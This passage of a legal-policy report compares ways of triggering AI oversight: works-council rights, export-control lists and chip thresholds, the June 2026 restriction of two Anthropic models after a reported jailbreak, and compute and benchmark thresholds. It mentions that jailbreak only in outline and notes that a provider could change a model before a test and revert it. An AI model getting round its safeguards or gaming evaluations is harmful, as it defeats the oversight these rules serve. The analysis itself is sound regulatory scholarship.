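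The promised faster introduction must be "im Einklang mit den Mitbestimmungsrechten des Betriebsrats" (in keeping with the works council's co-determination rights). The coalition therefore accepted that the process is too slow, but did not adopt the employers' remedy, an actual-use requirement. That requirement would remove the works council's right over monitoring for most AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with the coalition's condition. The programme was not hostile to co-determination in general, since in the next point the coalition promises to close a loophole through which companies avoid employee representation at board level.

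In early September, employers called for faster procedures and for limits on works councils' involvement in certain cases, so that companies could act more freely in crises and restructuring, as dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reports. IG Metall rejected the proposals, according to dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026). The dispute was about reorganising companies rather than agreeing on software updates, but the unions had reason to suspect that any concession on updates would become a precedent.

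In early December, the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) stated that the DGB and the employers' confederation BDA had agreed on a joint position on the opportunities AI offers the economy, but not on the role of co-determination. If this was their answer to point 20, it came weeks after the deadline and left out the part the coalition most needed. The objective test remains in force, and the coalition must now either draft a change without a joint proposal or leave the matter to the courts and framework agreements.

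A procedural change would fit the July text better than a new trigger. Elsewhere in the same programme, the coalition wants applications to public authorities to count as approved after four months unless the authority says it needs to examine them further. It has not proposed this for works councils, but a similar deadline for software updates would address the complaint about delay without changing the objective test. The deadline would have to start only once the employer had explained what the update can record, because a works council could otherwise lose its co-determination right by failing to respond to a function it did not know about.

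## Dual-use export control: technical lists, end-use rules and AI

Export control relies only partly on capability triggers. It applies mainly to dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or other security uses. A company that sells a sufficiently precise machine tool abroad needs a government licence, whether the customer makes watches or missile parts. This rule covers only items on an official list. Other export rules depend on the buyer's plans, the buyer's identity or the purpose the item was designed for, and the United States has used several of them to control AI.

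### Lists, catch-all controls and named customers

EU Regulation 2021/821 governs dual-use exports. Under Article 3, an exporter needs authorisation to send any item listed in Annex I out of the EU. Annex I runs to hundreds of pages and describes most items by technical parameters such as precision, frequency or computing speed. The advantage of this list-based control is that an engineer can check a product against the list without knowing anything about the customer. The United States has a similar list in its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department administers. The US licence requirement also depends on the destination, so a chip may need a licence for export to one country but not to another.

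No list covers everything that could contribute to a weapon. Article 4 therefore includes a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items with a dangerous end use. The main dangerous uses are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the missiles that deliver them, and any military use in a country under an arms embargo. An ordinary pump is not on the list, but it needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be going to a nerve gas plant. An exporter that discovers this itself must notify the authorities, which decide whether to require a licence.

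End-use rules depend on the customer's intention, whereas the AI Act depends mainly on the provider's. An exporter that knows where the pump is going cannot escape these rules by describing it as dairy equipment. Their weakness is that they depend on what the exporter knows, and an exporter that asks no questions may never find out. American regulations therefore count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and let the authorities infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to look. The Commerce Department also publishes warning signs for exporters, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.

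Some rules depend only on who the customer is. The American Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals, and for many of them an exporter needs a licence for anything the EAR cover, even harmless items. The telecoms company Huawei has been on it since 2019. The government predicts what a customer will do from its past conduct and connections, so the list serves as a proxy for intended use. Exporters can check a name in seconds, but a listed customer can buy through a new company until officials notice.

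| Layer | Fact that triggers the licence requirement | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based control | The item's properties | Article 3 and Annex I | Commerce Control List |
| Catch-all control | A known or suspected end use | Articles 4 and 5 | Part 744 of the EAR |
| Named end users | The customer's identity | Separate sanctions laws | Entity List |

Governments can also impose a licence requirement on a single exporter by letter. Article 4 provides for this in the EU, and the US version is called an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect at once, and the exporter's competitors may not know about it.

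### "Specially designed" in American law

Many list entries also cover parts and software "specially designed" for a listed product. In everyday English, the phrase refers to the designer's intent. The definition in section 772.1 of the EAR, in effect since October 2013, combines that intent with what the item can do.

The definition first catches any item whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance described in the list entry. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed product. Both tests apply whether or not anyone intended a military use.

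A second paragraph releases some parts, accessories and software, but never a complete machine. It releases screws and washers, as well as any part that matches one already in production for an unlisted product. The other main grounds for release depend on what the developers knew at the time. A part qualifies if they expected it to serve both listed and unlisted products, or if they developed it for general use with no particular product in mind.

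Suppose a company makes a cooling fan that fits a listed thermal camera. The first paragraph controls the fan because it is for use in a listed product. If the company's design brief lists both the camera and an ordinary projector as uses for the fan, the second paragraph releases it. If a rival designed an identical fan for the camera alone, that fan stays controlled, at least until an unlisted product with such a fan goes into production. The two paragraphs can therefore treat identical fans differently, which a trigger based only on capability could not do.

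To obtain a release, the exporter has to prove this history with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. This makes the test harder to manipulate than the AI Act's intended-purpose test, since an AI provider can rewrite its terms of use the day before a sale. But the test also favors companies that keep good archives, and it does not assess what the buyer will do with the fan.

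For AI, the release for general-purpose software matters most. If a developer can show that it built a language model for general use, the model will rarely count as specially designed for a listed weapon, even if weapons engineers find it useful. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, by contrast, a broad description without exclusions brings a system under the rules. The difference is reasonable because the American definition is meant to spare ordinary trade, while the Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding duties by being vague.

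### Cyber-surveillance items in EU law

EU export law also uses the term "specially designed", but without the American definition. Article 2 of Regulation 2021/821 defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by taking or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Annex I lists some of these items, including equipment for intercepting mobile phones.

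Article 5 is a catch-all control for unlisted items. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities inform it that an item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns of such an intended use through its own checks, it must notify the authorities. The outcome therefore depends on the designer's purpose, the foreign customer's intended use and what the exporter or the authorities know, and a case can fail on any one of these.

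The Commission's October 2024 guidelines explain the design condition. The item's technical features must be suitable for covert surveillance and objectively enable it. Covert surveillance must also have been the main purpose of developing the item, though it may have other uses. The first requirement closely resembles the German labour courts' test of objective suitability, but those courts refused to read the second into the word "meant".

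The Commission considers surveillance covert if the people affected cannot readily perceive it and so cannot avoid it or change their behaviour. Cameras that film people in public places fall outside the definition because they do not take data from information or telecommunication systems. Software that recognises faces in stored video can be covered, but only if its developer built it mainly for covert surveillance. Whether the camera over the shop door is covered would therefore depend on what its software was built for. The meeting assistant would almost certainly not be covered, since its developer built it to write minutes and the people in the meeting normally know that it is running.

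The main-purpose condition leaves a large gap for general AI. A secret police force could use an ordinary language model to read thousands of intercepted messages and identify the government's critics. Nobody developed the model mainly for covert surveillance, so Article 5 would not apply even if the exporter knew the plan. A member state could still require a licence on public security or human rights grounds under Article 9, but it would have to act on its own. The gap was smaller when the legislators accepted it in 2021, because a police force then needed specialised software for this kind of analysis.

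### Chips built to stay below the line

Engineers can design a product to fall below a published threshold. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences to export advanced AI chips to China, but only for chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

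Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its performance was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link speed was exactly 600, and the rule covered it. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a link speed of 400. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer H100. Its performance was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but its slower link kept it off the list. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

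In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link speed criterion. It kept the threshold of 4,800, renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many smaller chips. Exporters now needed a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if the density was at least 5.92. For a band of weaker chips, they needed a licence or at least had to notify the government first. That band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

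Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, which was 1.3% below 2,400. Its area was about 814 square millimetres, giving a density of 2.9, which was also below the threshold.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Caught by the 2022 thresholds | Caught by the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
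| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 was weak at training models but could read its memory faster than the H100, which helps when a finished model answers questions. Commerce's limits did not cover memory speed, so Nvidia could keep it high. In April 2025 the government closed this gap by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, because of the risk that the chip would end up in a supercomputer. By July it had changed its mind and promised to grant the licences.

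Even the chip entry depends on more than capability. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The law can therefore treat a gaming card and a server chip with the same TPP and density differently, partly because of how they are marketed.

### The chip rules now in force

TPP now also affects how the government decides on licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) in January. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence to export such chips to China, but they now review applications case by case when the exporter meets certain conditions. The Bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and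 AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so this time the government seems to have fitted the threshold to a product.

Some conditions concern capability and use. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export, and the buyer must screen remote users. The laboratory's results are better evidence than the provider's own description, which the AI Act relies on. Other conditions protect American supply. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The Bureau expected the new policy to bring about 100 more applications a year.

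Controls based on a chip's technical specifications do not help if the customer can use the chip without importing it. As TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. A new American rule has restricted such access since 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

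The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The trigger depends on the amount of computing power, the customer's nationality and the exporter's knowledge, but not on what the customer computes. A Chinese hospital group that rented 800 H200s to read X-rays would exceed the threshold.

To stop customers from splitting their orders, Commerce counted the capacity of data centres together if they share work over a network. But a company that rented 700 H200s from each of two unconnected centres would stay below the threshold at both, as long as neither centre had other such customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep these customers' computing separate.

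The rule also covers a later change of use. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for local customers and later wants to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, a licence requirement can apply to the chips it already has. Such a change is easier to prove than a deployer's new purpose under the AI Act, because the data centre's contracts and bills show how much computing power it sells and to whom.

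The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there could be diverted. Buyers owned by American companies are exempt. Data centres that already serve the restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

### AI models under the existing lists

Chips have fixed properties that a laboratory can measure. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains in a guide for exporters that the lists are harder to apply to AI models. Export lists have separate categories for software and technology, and a trained model could fall under either. Technology here means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

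Export controls cover software that the list names or that was specially designed or modified for a listed item. They cover technology only if it is "required" to reach the listed performance. Most general models meet neither condition. The EU list, for example, covers software specially designed to generate or deliver programs that break into computers. A general language model may be able to write such programs, but its developer did not specially design it for that. A version trained only to write them might well be on the list.

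SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as required for a weapon. Training data are better evidence of purpose, because people choose and label them with a goal in mind. If a company labels 50,000 thermal images of tanks, for example, its purpose is fairly clear. Many arms manufacturers commission their own data, which makes their models easier to classify than one an army buys off the shelf.

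Another gap is that the lists generally exempt software and information in the public domain, so a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will usually need no licence. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once the weights are public, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one such chokepoint, since a foreign user still needs computers to run the model.

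Catch-all controls cover unlisted models, but only for the end uses they name. Enforcement is difficult because a model crosses a border as a file transfer that customs officers don't see. SIPRI recommends that governments publish the AI end uses they consider most dangerous and clarify when a model is "required" or "specially designed". It also suggests new list entries, such as one for face recognition. It does not recommend controlling every widely applicable model, which in its view would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

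The United States briefly adopted a list entry for AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule imposed export controls on the weights of the largest unpublished models, measuring size by training computation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce did not formally remove the entry until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, though some accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the end of the rule.

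### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce directly restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a general-use model, three days earlier. The related Mythos 5 had advanced cybersecurity abilities. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

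Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Commerce cited. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

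The first of these is an end-use rule, but Commerce applied it to every foreign person, whatever their country or plans, so a pharmacist in Canada lost access under a rule about hostile military intelligence. The order was legally based on intended use, but its breadth makes sense only if Commerce was worried about what the models could do.

Commerce did not state that worry in the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received no specific details but understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Public accounts of its seriousness conflict. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw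 the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had found only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

Outsiders cannot settle this from the public record because neither side published the demonstration. But the dispute raises two questions for anyone writing a capability trigger. The first is whether a model's capability means what it does with its safeguards on or what a determined user can get it to do. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so the second reading would make every safeguard legally irrelevant. The second question is whether an ability should count if competing models also have it. If GPT-5.5 could do the same, restricting Fable alone removed little danger, and Commerce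 would have had to cover both models or neither to apply the trigger consistently.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised the second question within a week. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked whether the ability was unique to one model and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked what criteria Anthropic would have to meet to get the restriction lifted. Exporters of machine tools can find the answers to equivalent questions in the published list.

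### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's authority also depended on whether an export had taken place. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control. The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including people who might be needed to fix the jailbreak. The government could instead control dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, or all access to the model, which is what it did.

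Access is the hardest of the three to justify treating as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export control agency said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

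Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument that access to a model is an export. A foreign company can ask a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Access might then amount to a slow release of the technology itself. But the EAR do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should make access to a model an export when it does not make sharing a program one.

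Outputs are a more promising basis, because a user in another country receives them. As Just Security notes, an adversary that can obtain the outputs it wants does not need the weights. An output could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a listed item. But Commerce did not identify any such item, and most of what Fable produced was unrelated to weapons.

Commerce also skipped steps that might have exposed these problems. The members of Congress asked whether it had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they read the Export Control Reform Act to require for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control agency, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that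 Commerce had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick referring to an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable by 1 July. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments, so the trigger came to depend partly on the company's future conduct.

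### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that provided for voluntary cooperation and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that mandatory licensing arrived anyway. Conner's October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), described a de facto licensing system whose rules the administration had not released. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the framework and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

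He had argued more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together amount to licensing, although no single step does. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change bad news. In July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad release.

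The description fits what happened to these models, because a company that waits for official approval before it sells a product faces something very like a licence requirement, regardless of the executive order's wording. The claim that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is plausible but rests on timing. Conner also concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the lack of public rules, disclosure and court review.

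*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that a classified threshold determines which models fall under the voluntary framework. A secret threshold is harder to design around than the published one Nvidia stayed below with the H20. But developers cannot tell in advance whether it applies to them, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it equally. Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional solution: Commerce would publish a temporary list entry once it had identified the technical parameters of concern.

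### What carries over to systems used at home

An export licence applies to a transfer, which the exporter knows about in advance and the government can stop before it happens. Many of the harms that domestic oversight is meant to prevent involve no transfer. An employer that starts using the meeting assistant for appraisals, for example, ships nothing. The November rule on data centres comes closest to a continuing duty, but it measures how much computing power a customer receives, and a labour inspector could not use that to learn how a manager uses meeting transcripts.

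The two kinds of law also protect different people. Export control treats foreign recipients as the danger and largely trusts users at home, while domestic oversight of AI often protects people from those home users, such as employers or public authorities. A licence application involves the exporter, its customer and the government. If the system will rate employees, nobody represents them in the application, whereas a German works council can negotiate over the system before the employer introduces it.

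A licence requirement can also affect people it isn't aimed at. Commerce's order was about foreign access, but American customers lost Fable too, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to it. A requirement to test a model, report incidents or appoint a supervisor can leave the model available while the authorities investigate.

Export control's experience with evidence transfers better to AI. Independent laboratories can verify what a chip does, and AI regulators could similarly commission tests of models, although a model's abilities are harder to establish. The American rule on documents from the time of development could also strengthen the AI Act. A provider that claimed its assistant was meant only to write minutes would have to produce its original design papers and marketing plans, and a plan to sell "team performance insights" would be hard to reconcile with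 that claim.

The history of the chip thresholds suggests that companies may design around any published number. Nvidia had a compliant product on sale within weeks of the first rule, and the Commerce Department took a year to respond. A software provider could adapt even faster, by updating a model before a test and reversing the update afterwards.

Export controls also cannot replace domestic rules, because even a perfectly effective export control would leave American employers free to use Fable on their own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that the United States could regulate it better domestically without stifling competition. Their first point is stronger for models than for chips, because anyone can easily copy a published model.

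## Capability thresholds for AI models

A developer can owe oversight duties under the AI Act before anyone has chosen a use for its product. The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on intended purpose, but it has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The heaviest duties under these rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California and New York use thresholds ten times higher. All three thresholds measure the computation used in training, which is only loosely related to what a model can do.

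### The AI Act's second track

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It calls a model with these capabilities a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk specific to such models that could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and spread through the many products built on one model.

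The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

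The European Commission's page on *Article 51*, which covers classification under the Act, gives two routes into this category. A model qualifies if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, and the presumption about computation is part of this route. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

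The Commission bases designations on the criteria in Annex XIII. They include the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the annex contains no method for weighing these criteria against each other.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act is mainly a capability trigger, but it also takes actual use into account by considering a model's number of users, which is unrelated to its ability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study from the Commission's research service, gives bias as an example of a risk that grows with a model's popularity. A mediocre model that half of Europe's employers used could therefore be classified as posing systemic risk.

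According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". Under the guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2025, it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing what the model can do (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A promise to sell the model only for harmless purposes would probably not help, because it would not change what the model can do.

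Lawyers disagree about whether high capability is enough by itself. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must have high capability and also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. But Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats systemic risks as the result of particularly high capabilities. The provider's right to object fits a middle position, in which high capability is enough unless the provider shows that its model is an exception.

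### The thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish safety information before release and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

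New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different second condition, a computing cost above $100 million. Later amendments aligned it with California's law, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Company revenue | Irrelevant | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Above $500 million for the heavier duties |
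| Provider can contest the threshold's effect | Yes | No | No |
| Start of duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance and doesn't depend on what a model can do, so a start-up and a large company can have different duties for equally capable models. Unlike the EU, the American laws don't infer capability from computation. Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model by definition, regardless of what it can do.

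### Working out the computation

Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then multiplying the result by 6. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct the model.

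Suppose two companies each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. One model has 400 billion parameters and the other has 70 billion:

- 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25
- 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24

The larger model is over the EU threshold but well below the American one, and the smaller model is below both. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the EU threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

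The formula can overstate training compute for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25 operations, most of which never took place.

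### What the estimate leaves out

The formula covers only the main training run, but developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematical problems. As Carey notes, the EU figure includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, and SB 53 expressly counts later training. If the 70-billion-parameter model needed another 4 × 10^24 operations for these steps, its total would be 1.03 × 10^25, and its provider would have to notify the Commission.

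When another company trains a model further, it can be unclear whether the result counts as a new model. For high-risk systems, the Act's test depends partly on whether the purpose has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) points out that this test does not work for general-purpose models, which have no intended purpose. It suggests comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to the same questions, or using a measure that is easier to obtain, such as the amount of computation spent on the change.

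The European Commission (2025) uses computation as a stand-in for capability. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company could add a good deal of information about pathogens to the model with a tiny fraction of that computation.

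Thresholds based on training computation leave out computation at the time of use. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes a 500-token answer performs about 7 × 10^13 operations. If it makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and picks the best, it performs 2,000 times as many, and on hard problems the result may be much better, but its training computation is unchanged. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but the direction of the effect is right. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expresses doubt that the Act's phrase about computation "used for its training" can be read to cover this source of ability.

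The thresholds also don't account for tools. A model with web search can find facts it never learned, and one with a calculator can avoid arithmetic mistakes. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises policymakers to specify which tools a model may use during assessment. Otherwise, two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they allowed it different tools.

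Even the compute that the law does count is hard to check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves, and no government has an independent technical way to verify them. The Commission's new enforcement powers should help, since a training run of this size leaves invoices and electricity bills, but the Commission first has to suspect that the run exists.

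### Why legislators count computation anyway

Computation is only a proxy for ability. Its main advantage is that a developer knows before training starts whether it will cross the threshold, because it reserves computers months ahead, whereas it cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers that testers think of, whereas counting the operations used in training does not require anyone to foresee specific dangers. It proposes using tests to adjust the compute threshold over time, not to replace it. The limits of testing are a good reason to look closely at very large training runs, but not to ignore small ones, where testers could also miss dangers.

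*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein-design model, could help with some stages of making a biological weapon. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, so it would be classed as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. The Commission would also have to accept that a protein-design model is "general-purpose", which is far from obvious. Even a more dangerous model could fall outside the systemic-risk rules if it were too specialised to count as general-purpose.

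The proxy also covers too many models as computers get cheaper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that computation for the leading models has doubled about every six months, which is a 64-fold increase in three years. Carey puts the number of models above 10^25 at around twenty-five in 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although Article 51(3) requires it to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art.

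The legal definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models of the day, so it changes as those models improve. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may now be far behind them, and its provider should have a strong case for an exemption. Exemptions that the law allows only "exceptionally" would then become quite ordinary.

### Replacing computation with test scores

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, sets out how a regulator could measure high-impact capabilities directly. It collects the results of 33 models on four public tests: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

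They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models from one another. That combination accounted for 69% of the variation, which suggests that the four tests largely measure the same general ability. A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, each a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

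The regulator picks a reference model, and that model's score is the threshold. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. To save money, a provider could stop testing early if its model did badly on the first test, for example by scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

Four of their models show how much the two triggers can differ. The computation figures below equal 6 × parameters × tokens, based on the sizes the developers published.

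| Model | Training computation | Above 10^25 | Test score | Above GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | −0.02 | No |

The triggers give the same result only for the last model. DeepSeek-V3 did much better than Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the computation. A provider in Meta's position could use results like these to contest the presumption, and the Commission could use them to pursue DeepSeek.

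However, the results depend heavily on the reference model. The researchers considered GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If the threshold had been o1-preview's score of 2.79, only that model and o3-mini would have reached it. Choosing the reference model is a political decision about how many companies to regulate, not a statistical one.

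Burden and colleagues address the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose at all. Their method rates more than 16,000 test questions by how much they demand of abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding text. A model's level in each ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, and its overall level is the average across abilities. The researchers want to tie the scale to people, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3, but this would require testing large numbers of volunteers.

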